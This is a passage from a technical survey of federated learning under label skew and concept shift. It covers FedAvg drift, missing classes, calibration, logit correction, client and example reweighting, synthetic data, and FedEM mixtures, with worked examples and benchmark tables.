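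A global model that does worse than local models on local test data may therefore have nothing wrong with it. Local models can do better just by fitting the class proportions. A's rule, for example, errs 90% of the time at B and 50% of the time on the pooled data. A fairer local test first applies the logit shift to the global model, using only the client's class counts. At A, the shift adds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ to the log-odds of class 1. The error falls to 10%, the same as always guessing class 1, but the cross-entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.25, compared with 0.33 for always forecasting a 90% chance of class 1. The feature therefore improves predictions at A, although not accuracy. A personalized model that beats an unshifted global model may have learned only the client's class proportions.

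Guessing the majority class beats $y = x$ only when that class makes up more than 80% of a client's examples. If A had 70% class 1, guessing would err 30% of the time and $y = x$ would be the best rule at A too.

### One step per round does no harm

Let $\hat R_k(w)$ be the average loss on client $k$'s $n_k$ examples. If every client takes one gradient step on all its data and the server averages by data size, the new model is

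$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\big(w - \eta \nabla \hat R_k(w)\big) = w - \eta \nabla \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \hat R_k(w) = w - \eta \nabla \hat R(w).$$

The right side is gradient descent on the pooled data. The calculation doesn't depend on the labels, so it holds even if each client has a single class. Training therefore produces exactly the model that central training would, with the same empirical risk and generalization gap.

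The equality requires that the loss on one example not depend on the other examples in the batch. Batch normalization, a network layer that rescales activations using the batch's mean and variance, violates this. In *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning*, Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues (2019) split the CIFAR-10 photos among five clients with two classes each and synchronized the clients after every step. A ResNet20 network with batch normalization was still 39% less accurate than on evenly mixed data. Group normalization, which computes its statistics within each example, avoided this drop in accuracy, and all their models reached high accuracy with it when clients communicated at every step.

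### Many local steps

When clients take more than one step per round, each starts to move toward its own best predictor, which includes its own logit shift. The damage depends on how these shifts average out. In the binary example, logistic regression models the log-odds of class 1 as $a + bx$. Both clients' optima have the same slope $b$, and their intercepts lie 2.2 above and 2.2 below the pooled one. If both clients train to convergence, the average of their models is exactly the pooled model.

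That relies on symmetry. If B has 50% class 1 instead of 10%, the pooled data have 70% class 1, but averaging the two intercepts gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The results differ because the server averages the clients' log-odds, which isn't generally the same as taking the log-odds of the average proportion.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, bounded the distance between FedAvg's parameters and those of centralized training. If both start a round at the same point and take $T$ steps, the bound is a weighted average over clients of

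$$\eta \sum_y |P_k(y) - P(y)| \sum_{j=1}^{T-1} a_k^{\,j}\, g,$$

where $g$ stands for the largest per-class gradient and $a_k \ge 1$ grows with the step size. With $T = 1$ the inner sum is empty and the bound is zero, as in the calculation above. It then grows at least in proportion to $T-1$. The derivation deliberately ignores generalization error, so the bound describes the training and gives no information about the gap.

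In practice, extra local steps can also improve accuracy. In the FedLC paper, FedAvg on moderately skewed CIFAR-10 data reached 54% accuracy with one pass over the local data per round, 77% with five and 81% with twenty. On SVHN, a set of house-number photos, it reached 82%, 89% and 87%. The harm appeared as diminishing returns on CIFAR-10 and a small decline on SVHN, which is a small drawback if communication is the bottleneck.

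### Missing classes

Local training harms accuracy on a class more when the client has no examples of it than when it has a few. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class $y$ is the predicted probability of $y$, minus one if $y$ is the correct label. If no example has that label, every example pushes the logit down. The FedLC paper measured the effect on accuracy with five clients after 400 rounds. One round of local training raised accuracy on each client's common classes above the global model's, lowered it sharply on rare classes, and left it near zero on missing ones.

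Zhao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients and measured skew as $\sum_y |P_k(y) - P(y)|$, which reaches 1.8 when each client has a single class. Their accuracy curve shows how much of the total drop in accuracy comes from this extreme.

| Distance from the population's class mix | 0 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.764 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg accuracy, % | 81.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 54.4 | 44.0 |

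A client has a distance of 1.62 if, for example, 91% of its images are in one class and 1% are in each of the others. Accuracy had fallen by 12 points at that distance, and removing the remaining images of the other classes lowered it by another 25.

Ye and colleagues tested the same extreme, one class per client, in a variant of federated learning in which clients exchange predictions on a shared set of unlabelled images instead of model parameters. Their method lets a client label an image "unknown" if it has hardly seen that image's class, and the server gives less weight to clients that do so. It reached 67.3% accuracy, while earlier methods were close to random guessing. However, it needs the shared images, which many federations don't have.

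### Clients that sit out a round

Averaging the clients' updates after one local step matches a gradient step on the pooled data only if every client participates. If 100 clients each hold one of ten classes, with ten clients per class, and the server samples ten clients, each class has a 33% chance of being absent from the round, so a typical round trains on six or seven classes. A single step is still correct on average over the random choice of clients, but it is noisy. With many local steps, the round also pushes down the logits of the absent classes.

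Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *WHERE to Generate Matters*, ran FedAvg on skewed CIFAR-10 data, first with 20 clients, half of them taking part in each round, and then with 100 clients, a tenth of them taking part. Accuracy was lower with 100 clients at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 (50.2%, down from 55.5%) but higher at 0.05 (43.4%, up from 39.2%). The amount of data per client also changed, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the participation rate. SCAFFOLD, which corrects each client's steps for drift, lost 8 to 9 points at both Dirichlet parameters, plausibly because its estimates of a client's gradient become outdated when the client rarely takes part.

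### A training mix that differs from the target mix

Even perfect optimization can't correct for training data whose class proportions differ from those of the target population. If client A in the binary example has nine times as much data as B, weighting by data size makes the pooled data 82% class 1, and the best predictor for that mix always predicts 1. It is wrong 18% of the time on the training mix, compared with 20% for $y = x$. But on a population with balanced classes, it is wrong 50% of the time. Central training on the same pooled data would have the same problem.

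Most benchmarks leave this problem out. *FedLTLib* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning with rare classes, distinguishes skew between clients from imbalance in the overall class mix, and describes skewed clients with a balanced overall mix as the traditional research set-up. So accuracy on such benchmarks measures how well training handles drift and missing classes, but gives little information about the effect of a mismatch with the target.

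### Accuracy against the Dirichlet parameter

A smaller Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ means more skew. FedLTLib and the FedLC paper use a common version of the Dirichlet split that divides each class's examples among the clients, instead of drawing a class mix for each client. Clients then also differ in size, so these experiments include some quantity skew.

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *FedCal*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Sample-level Client Drift Mitigation*, and Lee and colleagues all report FedAvg's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent:

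| Experiment | Clients (per round) | $\alpha=0.05$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | 20 (5) | – | 48.1 | 57.3 | 60.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | 100 (10) | – | 27.7 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 20 (10) | 39.2 | 55.5 | 67.5 | – |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 100 (10) | 43.4 | 50.2 | 65.1 | – |

Accuracy rises with $\alpha$ in every row, but it varies more between rows than within them. Xu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used 100 clients, ten per round, 200 rounds, ten local passes, a step size of 0.001 and batches of 64, yet their results at $\alpha = 0.1$ are 22 points apart. Xu and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18. For SCAFFOLD, the two results are 14.5% and 51.0%. An accuracy at a given $\alpha$ therefore means little without a run on evenly mixed data in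 the same set-up.

The effect of label skew also depends on the task. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) tested six levels of label skew. As skew increased, accuracy and convergence speed got steadily worse on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on the MNIST digits hardly changed until each client had only one label. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of published results, found that $\alpha \le 0.1$ often gives low or unstable accuracy, especially on harder datasets, and that values of 0.3 to 1 are usually more stable. Earlier, Hsieh and colleagues reported accuracy losses of 3% to 74% on CIFAR-10 for three communication-saving algorithms and four networks, with two classes per client. They also showed that label skew occurs naturally. In 736,005 geotagged Flickr photos of mammals, 92% of the kangaroos were in Oceania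 and 72% of the zebras were in Africa, after adjusting for the number of photos from each continent.

### Confidence under label skew

Label skew also affects whether a model's probabilities can be trusted. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The pooled model in the binary example is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, but at client A, events to which it gives 80% happen 97% of the time, and events to which it gives 20% happen 69% of the time.

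Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish local calibration error, measured on one client's distribution, from global calibration error, measured on the population. Their measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by the confidence of the top class and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. It can be low despite the problem just described. At A, the pooled model always predicts with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so its expected calibration error is zero. But it is right 97% of the time when $x = 1$ and 31% of the time when $x = 0$, and averaging over the two cases hides these differences from its confidence.

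They trained FedAvg with 20 clients, five per round. As $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.1, the global calibration error rose from 0.5% to 4.6% on MNIST, from 7.6% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.5% to 31.8% on CIFAR-100, though not at every step. They also prove that for some strongly convex loss the error after $R$ rounds is at least of order $\sqrt{G/2}/(\mu R^2)$, where $G$ bounds the KL divergence between a client's class proportions and the population's, and $\mu$ measures the loss's curvature. This lower bound shrinks to zero as $R$ grows, so it matters when training stops early but doesn't imply permanent miscalibration.

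Their remedy, FedCal, gives each client a small network that adjusts the logits without changing the order of the classes. In each round, the selected clients align their networks with a shared one and train them on local data, and the server then averages them. At $\alpha = 0.1$, FedCal lowered the global calibration error to 1.4%, 4.5% and 10.7% on the three datasets. Because the order stays the same, the model's predictions do not change, so FedCal can lower the population risk measured by cross-entropy but not by the share of mistakes.

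### Correcting the logits during training

The logit shift suggests a direct remedy for drift. Let client $k$ add $\log P_k(y)$ to its logits while it trains. The cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax of $f_y(x) + \log P_k(y)$ equals $P_k(y \mid x)$, which is proportional to $P_k(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. So the optimum is

$$f_y(x) = \log P(x \mid y) + \text{a constant shared by all classes}.$$

With this correction, the best predictor no longer depends on the client, so all clients train toward the same one. A class missing from a client's data gets a correction of $\log 0 = -\infty$ and drops out of the softmax, so local training no longer pushes its logit down. The uncorrected logits suit balanced classes, and adding $\log T(y)$ adapts them to any other target class proportions $T$.

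FedLC starts from this idea but subtracts $\tau n_y^{-1/4}$ from each logit, where $n_y$ is the client's number of examples in class $y$ and $\tau$ is a tuning constant. The exponent comes from a bound on test error to which each class contributes $1/(d_y \sqrt{n_y})$, where $d_y$ is the model's margin between that class and the others. For a fixed total margin, the sum of two such terms is smallest when $d_y$ is proportional to $n_y^{-1/4}$, so a class with 16 examples gets five times the margin of a class with 10,000.

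With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, the FedLC paper reports 54.6% accuracy against FedAvg's 37.6% at $\alpha = 0.05$, and 73.0% against 60.2% at 0.5. The gain was smaller or absent in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where FedLC scored 28.0% against FedAvg's 27.7% at $\alpha = 0.1$, 32.4% against 35.1% at 0.3, and 40.8% against 37.9% at 0.5. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, FedLC did worse than FedAvg at all three levels. Xu and colleagues were testing a rival method and their models were poorly trained, so these results don't refute FedLC, but they show that its benefit depends on the set-up.

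In principle, the correction lowers the training shortfall on class-balanced data because the clients' optima agree, and the margin rule is meant to reduce the gap for rare classes. The correction isn't meant to lower a client's ordinary empirical risk, since it gives up the shift that helps on local data. The experiments measure test accuracy, which estimates population risk, so they don't separate a lower training shortfall from a smaller gap.

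### Weighting the examples

Another remedy changes how much each example counts. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, consider clients whose training and test class mixes both differ. Client $k$ multiplies the loss on an example of class $y$ by the ratio

$$r_k(y) = \frac{\sum_j P^{\text{test}}_j(y)}{P^{\text{train}}_k(y)}.$$

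Under label skew, the expected loss on class $y$ is the same, $r_y(w)$, at every client, so client $k$'s expected weighted loss is $\sum_y P^{\text{train}}_k(y)\, r_k(y)\, r_y(w) = \sum_y \sum_j P^{\text{test}}_j(y)\, r_y(w)$. This is the sum of all clients' test risks, which does not depend on $k$. The calculation fails if a client has no training data from a class that occurs in the test data, because the ratio $r_k(y)$ is then infinite.

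The test labels are unknown, so their method, VRLS, estimates the ratios in two steps:

1. Each client trains a classifier on its labelled data, with a penalty on overconfident predictions.
2. It applies the classifier to unlabelled test inputs and finds the class ratios that make those inputs most likely.

The estimation error in the bound includes a term that shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of test inputs. But the whole bound is divided by the smallest class proportion, so it grows when a class is rare.

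With five clients, VRLS reached 75.2% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 54.7% for FedAvg and 82.7% with the true ratios. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding accuracies were 56.4%, 45.2% and 57.9%. With 100 clients and five per round, VRLS reached 53.5% and FedAvg 39.2%. With 200 clients, VRLS reached 62.2% and FedAvg 59.4%. The tests with 100 and 200 clients were single runs.

If the ratios are correct, weighting makes the empirical risk an unbiased estimate of the target population risk. This lowers population risk when the training and target class mixes differ. The unweighted empirical risk may well rise, and the generalization gap can widen, because a few heavily weighted examples determine more of the result.

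### Weighting the clients

If the server knows the target's class proportions $T(y)$, it can leave the clients' training alone and change the average. FedPALS, the method of Listo Zec and colleagues, chooses client weights $\alpha_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_y \Big(T(y) - \sum_i \alpha_i P_i(y)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{n_i}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a tuning constant, not the client weight $\lambda_k$ of earlier formulas. The first term matches the target mix. The second is the inverse of the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. A very large $\lambda$ gives FedAvg's weights, $n_i/n$.

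In the example where A has nine times as much data as B, suppose A has 900 examples and B has 100. Weighting the clients equally reproduces the balanced target, and the best predictor is again $y = x$, with an error of 20% instead of 50%. But the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to $1/(0.25/900 + 0.25/100) = 360$. FedPALS therefore accepts a wider expected generalization gap in exchange for an empirical risk that better matches the target, and whether population risk falls depends on how far the original mix was from that target.

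Listo Zec and colleagues prove that the weighted average is unbiased for the target if a weighted combination of the clients' class mixes can match the target's and each client takes one gradient step. The proof doesn't cover several local steps. They trained on nine CIFAR-10 clients and tested on a tenth with a different mix. With three classes per client, FedPALS reached 65.6% accuracy and FedAvg 44.0%, while FedAvg trained on clients with the target's own mix reached 85.5%. The first two accuracies had standard deviations of 8 to 10 points across random splits. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera photos, FedPALS performed about as well as FedAvg. Many classes there have few photos, so giving some clients little weight hurts training. Animals may also look different from camera to camera, which would violate the label-skew assumption.

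### Adding synthetic data

The most direct fix for a missing class is to supply examples of it. Zhao and colleagues shared a class-balanced set of real images, equal to 5% of the data, with all clients, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 30 points when the skew was extreme. Lee and colleagues use generated images instead in their method, FedEAS. Each client sets a per-class budget of $12\sqrt{\bar n_k}\,(1 - \tilde H_k)$, where $\bar n_k$ is its average number of images per class and $\tilde H_k$ is the entropy of its class mix on a scale from 0 to 1, and generates images for any class below that budget. A client with 2,500 images of one class out of ten would generate 189 for each of the other nine, while full balancing would take 2,500 for each.

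They compared ways of spending the same budget of 13,437 images on 20 CIFAR-10 clients at $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Synthetic images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 0 | 55.5% |
| Spread evenly over clients and classes | 13,437 | 64.4% |
| Only for missing classes | 13,437 | 70.2% |
| FedEAS, missing and scarce classes | 13,437 | 71.7% |
| Full balancing | 226,783 | 79.9% |

Filling only the missing classes achieved most of FedEAS's improvement, which is more evidence that absent classes cause much of the damage. At $\alpha = 0.3$, SCAFFOLD did better without any synthetic data, 75.3% against 73.1%.

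The image generator had trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which is the pooled data that a federation does not have. With an off-the-shelf generator, accuracy was lower, and FedEAS's lead over even spreading shrank from 6.3 points to 2.5 in peak accuracy. So the comparison between ways of allocating the budget is more trustworthy than the total gain. Synthetic images reduce drift, which should lower the empirical risk on the real pooled data, and they may also narrow the generalization gap by adding information that the clients' own images lack. Here, some of that information came from other clients' images through the generator, so the gain in population risk is an optimistic estimate for a real federation.

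## Identical feature marginals: what the assumption implies

Some theoretical work simplifies the problem by assuming that all clients have the same feature marginal, the distribution $P(x)$ of the inputs without their labels, so $P_k(x) = P(x)$ for every client $k$. This would fit an email provider whose users all receive the same newsletters but disagree about which ones are spam. Under label skew, by contrast, clients share the distribution of inputs within each class.

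Theorists assume identical feature marginals for two reasons. If $P(x)$ is the same everywhere, clients can differ only in $P_k(y \mid x)$, so a theorem about heterogeneity is about differences in how clients label the same input. The assumption also lets theorists avoid modelling the inputs. A classifier can estimate $P(y \mid x)$ without a model of how common $x$ is, but a method that combines several clients' distributions usually has to account for it. Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2021) adopt the assumption for this second reason in *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions*. They say that their analysis doesn't strictly need it, but that the general case requires generative models of the inputs.

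### Consequences for class proportions

If clients share $P(x)$ but have different class proportions, they must disagree about labels. Client $k$'s share of class $y$ is $P_k(y) = \sum_x P(x)\,P_k(y \mid x)$, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. Subtracting the same expression for client $j$ gives

$$P_k(y) - P_j(y) = \sum_x P(x)\,\big[P_k(y \mid x) - P_j(y \mid x)\big].$$

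If both clients labelled every input the same way, the right side would be zero. So if the left side isn't zero, $P(y \mid x)$ differs on inputs that occur, and what looked like label skew is concept shift. The average disagreement is also at least as large as the difference in class proportions. If one user marks 90% of the newsletters as spam and another marks 10%, their probabilities of "spam" for the same newsletter differ by at least 0.8 on average. Clients with equal class proportions can still disagree. For example, two users who want opposite halves of the newsletters both mark 50% as spam but disagree about every newsletter.

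Now suppose that clients share $P(x \mid y)$ as well, as in the standard definition of label skew. Then $P_k(x) = \sum_y P_k(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and equal marginals require

$$\sum_y \big[P_k(y) - P_j(y)\big]\,P(x \mid y) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This is a linear combination of the class-conditional distributions that equals zero. If those distributions are linearly independent, every coefficient must be zero, so the two clients have the same class proportions. They then share both $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$, and therefore the same joint distribution, so no heterogeneity is left.

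Exceptions require the class distributions $P(x \mid y)$ to be linearly dependent. With two classes, this means that $P(x \mid y)$ is the same for both, so the input carries no information about the label. With three, the inputs of one class could be an even mixture of the other two. A client with only the mixed class would then have the same $P(x)$ as a client with equal amounts of the others. Ordinary image classes are unlikely to be related in this way, so label skew and identical marginals normally cannot both hold. By the first proof, identical marginals also conflict with the looser definition of label skew, in which clients share $P(y \mid x)$ and differ in $P(y)$.

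### A floor under the loss of a shared model

When clients disagree about the same inputs, a single model that sees only $x$ can't satisfy all of them, and under squared loss the cost has a simple formula. Let the label be 0 or 1, write $p_k(x) = P_k(y=1 \mid x)$, and let the model predict $f(x)$ with loss $(f(x)-y)^2$. Client $k$'s expected loss at $x$ is $p_k(1-p_k) + (f-p_k)^2$. The first part is noise in the client's own labels, which no predictor can remove. Averaging the other part over clients with weights $\lambda_k$ gives

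$$\sum_k \lambda_k (f - p_k)^2 = (f - \bar p)^2 + \sum_k \lambda_k (p_k - \bar p)^2, \qquad \bar p(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k(x).$$

The second term remains even for the best shared prediction, $f = \bar p$. The expected loss of the best shared model therefore exceeds that of the clients' own best models by the variance of $p_k(x)$ across clients, averaged over $x$.

For example, let $x$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance and weight two clients equally.

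| | Client A | Client B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(y=1 \mid x=1)$ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $P(y=1 \mid x=0)$ | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Error of the best local rule | 10% (always 1) | 10% (always 0) | 10% |
| Error of the best shared rule, $y=x$ | 40% | 40% | 40% |

At both inputs, the clients' label probabilities lie 0.4 above and 0.4 below the average, so their variance is 0.16. A shared model's squared loss must exceed that of the local models by at least this much. Here the shared model's loss is 0.24 and the local models' is 0.08. The label-skew example had the same class proportions, 90% and 10%, and the same local errors, but its best shared rule was wrong only 20% of the time.

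The floor is present in both the empirical risk and the population risk, so it isn't part of the generalization gap. A global model can have a gap of zero and still be 0.16 worse than local models. More clients or more examples don't lower the floor, but a model that also receives the client's identity can avoid it, because it can give A and B different answers for the same $x$.

If the marginals differ, client $k$'s weight at input $x$ becomes $\lambda_k P_k(x) / \sum_j \lambda_j P_j(x)$. Two clients whose inputs never overlap then don't conflict, however differently they would label the same input. Identical marginals rule this out, because client $k$ has weight $\lambda_k$ at every input.

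### What one client's training does for another

Theory on domain adaptation, the problem of training on one distribution and testing on another, leads to the same conclusion. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *FedCiR*, start from a bound on the test error of a classifier $h$ that has three terms:

- its error on the training distribution;
- a distance between the two feature marginals;
- the average disagreement between the two labelling rules.

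Identical marginals remove only the distance term from the bound. In the example, the rule "always 1" errs 10% of the time at A, and A and B disagree by 0.8 at each input, so the bound on its error at B is 90%. Its actual error there is also 90%, so the bound can't be improved in this case. Methods that train clients to produce features with the same distribution can shrink the distance between marginals, but they don't resolve people's disagreement about newsletters.

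Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FedImpro*, ask how much one client's local training helps on the other clients' data. They measure success by the margin, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. Their theorem puts a lower limit on the margin on the other clients' data:

$$\text{margin on own training sample} \;-\; \big|\text{margin on own distribution} - \text{margin on own sample}\big| \;-\; 2\,C.$$

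Here $C$ is a Wasserstein distance between the clients' inputs, computed separately for each class and then averaged. It compares $P(x \mid y)$, so it can be positive even when the marginals are identical. In the example, $x=1$ for 56% of A's class-1 inputs and all of B's. For class 0, $x=1$ for none of A's inputs and 44% of B's. If the distance between the two inputs is 1, $C$ is 0.44, although the distance between the marginals is zero.

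So identical marginals don't guarantee that local training is useful at other clients. The theorem doesn't prove that it is useless there either, because results can be good even when the lower bound is low. The theorem also seems to need similar class proportions across clients. Two clients can share every $P(x \mid y)$, so that $C = 0$, while a model that favours one class has a wide margin at the client where that class is common and a narrow margin at the other.

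FedImpro splits the network into a feature extractor and a classifier. Each client estimates the distribution of its features and sends a noisy version to the server, and all clients then train their classifiers on their own features plus samples from the combined distribution. If clients draw as many samples as they have real examples, the classifier's contribution to the paper's measure of gradient differences falls to a quarter of its original size, while the extractor's contribution doesn't change.

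### An impossibility argument

If clients may disagree about anything, it isn't obvious that they should train together at all. Marfoq and colleagues argue that they would gain little, in five steps:

1. All clients share $P(x)$, and each client's $P(y \mid x)$ can be anything.
2. Other clients' labels then tell client $k$ nothing about its own labels. Their inputs still come from the right distribution, so client $k$ can use them as unlabelled data.
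3. Client $k$'s problem is therefore at least as hard as semi-supervised learning, which means learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.
4. In the worst case, no amount of unlabelled data reduces the number of labelled examples needed by more than a constant factor, which depends only on the class of models.
5. So federated learning saves client $k$ at most a constant factor in labelled examples, regardless of how many clients join or how much data they have.

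Identical marginals are a concession in this argument, because they make the other clients' inputs as relevant as possible.

Step 2 assumes that clients' labels can differ without limit. Real users agree about most messages, and if their disagreement is limited, pooling labels can still help. The result therefore doesn't apply to every federation with concept shift, but it shows that guaranteeing large savings requires some assumption that links the clients' labels.

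Step 4 is a conjecture that Ben-David, Lu and Pál published in 2008, and its proven versions are weaker than the step suggests. Mey and Loog (2019) survey them in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*. The main result, by Darnstädt and colleagues in 2013, covers the realizable case, where some model in the class labels every example correctly. It shows that a learner with only labelled data, if allowed twice the error of one that also has unlabelled data, needs at most order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many labels. Here $\varepsilon$ is the target error and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. If $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 4,600, so a "constant" saving could be very large. Mey and Loog also cite a class of models for which the saving reaches the order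 of the VC dimension for some marginals.

*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives an example of how unlabelled data can help this much. There are 10,000 possible inputs, and each model in the class gives the same label to all but at most 100 of them. The class has VC dimension 201. But if $P(x)$ is uniform, a client can predict the label of a single example everywhere, with an expected error of at most about 2%. If half of the probability lies on the 100 exceptions, however, this rule is no better than guessing. The client therefore needs to know that $P(x)$ is close to uniform, and on the order of 100 unlabelled examples are enough to check. Other clients could supply those examples even if they disagreed about every label.

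Dughmi and Pour prove that a learner with only labelled data can match every guarantee that unlabelled data can certify in this way, but may need roughly the square of the number of labelled examples. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) examines whether unlabelled data can remove the need for these extra labelled examples, and whether a practical algorithm could use the unlabelled data.

Step 4 also compares worst cases, taking the hardest labelling that the class allows for each $P(x)$. Unlabelled data can help more when $P(x)$ gives information about the labels. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, construct a problem with two inputs where the probability of label 1 at each input equals the probability of that input. With $\ell$ labelled examples, the excess error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and adding $\ell^2$ unlabelled ones improves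 this to $1/\ell$. This example doesn't help clients who disagree, because if $P(x)$ determines the label probabilities, clients with the same $P(x)$ also have the same label probabilities, and there is no concept shift.

A looser link between inputs and labels does help clients. Mey and Loog describe an example by Niyogi in which all inputs lie on an unknown closed curve, with one label on each half. Clients can learn the curve from each other's inputs, and each client then needs only a few labels to find the two points where its own labels switch, even if those points differ between clients. Without knowledge of the curve, the class of models has infinite VC dimension.

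However, Göpfert and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can't make an unlearnable problem learnable if the amount of unlabelled data is a fixed function of the number of labelled examples. This is because a learner with enough labelled examples could discard some of the labels and use the same method. In Niyogi's example, the learner knows the curve itself, whereas a federation has only a finite sample from it.

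### Noisy labels

Realizability excludes most concept shift of practical interest. Client A in the example gives the same input label 1 only 80% of the time, so no model can reproduce its labels exactly. Without realizability, the learner tries to come close to the best model in the class, which is called the agnostic case. Marfoq and colleagues noted in 2021 that the conjecture was still open in the agnostic case.

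Göpfert and colleagues consider two models that disagree on some region, where both labels are almost equally likely but with a slight bias toward one model's predictions or the other's. The bias is of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, so $\ell$ labelled examples can't reliably show its direction, and knowing $P(x)$ doesn't help because it is the same in both cases. The excess error therefore can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, a rate that a learner with only labelled data already achieves when the VC dimension is finite. This argument works for almost any $P(x)$, but the size of the lower bound depends on the probability of the region of disagreement.

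Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*, also get the dependence on the VC dimension $d$ right. They point out that the classical lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ labelled examples uses a single marginal, uniform over $d$ inputs that the class can label in every way. The bound therefore holds even for a learner that knows $P(x)$, and it matches what a learner without that knowledge can achieve. So for the hardest marginal, other clients' inputs can help by at most a constant factor, which here doesn't grow with $d$. But the 2008 conjecture is that one constant works for every $P(x)$, which neither result proves.

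Devale and colleagues also show that if a client training alone accepts 1.1 times the best model's error, the remaining error term shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, so the client has less to gain from joining a federation.

### Clients as mixtures

Marfoq and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by linking the clients' labels. They assume that $M$ underlying distributions exist and that client $k$ draws each example from distribution $m$ with probability $\pi_{km}$. The client's labelling rule is then

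$$P_k(y \mid x) = \sum_m \frac{\pi_{km}\,p_m(x)}{\sum_j \pi_{kj}\,p_j(x)}\; p_m(y \mid x).$$

In general, the weights depend on how likely each distribution is to produce $x$, so a client would have to model its inputs. If the marginals are identical, $p_m(x)$ cancels and leaves $P_k(y \mid x) = \sum_m \pi_{km}\, p_m(y \mid x)$. Each client's best predictor is then a weighted average of $M$ shared classifiers, with weights that do not depend on $x$.

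Clients A and B from the example fit this pattern with three rules: "always 1", "$y = x$" and "always 0". A's weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which gives 1.0 at $x=1$ and 0.8 at $x=0$. B's weights are 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Other clients' labels become useful again because all clients can learn the three rules together. Each client then needs to find only two weights of its own, because the three sum to 1.

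Their algorithm, FedEM, learns the classifiers and the weights together. A round has five steps:

1. The server sends all $M$ classifiers to the clients.
2. For each of its examples, a client computes the probability that it came from distribution $m$, which is proportional to $\pi_{km}\, e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is classifier $m$'s loss on the example.
3. The client sets $\pi_{km}$ to the average of these probabilities over its examples.
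4. It trains each classifier on its data, weighting every example by its probability for that classifier, and returns the $M$ classifiers but keeps the weights $\pi_{km}$ to itself.
5. The server averages each classifier over the clients.

With the cross-entropy loss, $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If two classifiers have equal weights and gave the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the example counts 75% toward the first and 25% toward the second. The method needs about $M$ times as much computation and communication as FedAvg. Marfoq and colleagues mostly used $M = 3$ and found that larger values added little on CIFAR-10. They prove that training converges to a stationary point of the likelihood, but this result concerns the training loss and doesn't bound the generalization gap.

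A new client downloads the trained classifiers and computes only its weights. To test this, Marfoq and colleagues trained on 80% of the clients and let the remaining 20% join afterwards. The table gives the average test accuracy (%) on these new clients, with accuracy on their training data in parentheses. "Tuned" means the client trained the FedAvg model for one pass over its own data.

| Dataset | How clients differ | FedAvg | FedAvg, tuned | FedEM |
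|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | built to fit the assumptions | 68.6 (70.0) | 69.1 (72.1) | 73.0 (74.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet label split | 77.3 (77.5) | 80.4 (80.5) | 85.9 (90.7) |
| EMNIST | Dirichlet label split | 83.4 (82.7) | 83.7 (92.9) | 84.0 (83.3) |
| CIFAR-100 | split by label hierarchy | 41.1 (42.1) | 36.5 (55.3) | 47.5 (46.6) |
| FEMNIST | by writer | 78.3 (80.9) | 74.2 (84.2) | 79.1 (81.5) |
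| Shakespeare | by character in the plays | 46.7 (47.1) | 40.2 (93.0) | 46.7 (46.6) |

On Shakespeare, tuning a whole network on one character's lines produced 93.0% accuracy on the training data and 40.2% on new data. FedEM had no such gap, since a new client fits only two free parameters. On CIFAR-100, new clients reached 47.5%, compared with 44.1% for participating clients in the main experiment. Marfoq and colleagues suspect that the new clients' weights compensate for overfitting, because the clients choose those weights on data that the classifiers never saw. These clients need labelled data, unlike the unseen clients in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, who received a finished global model.

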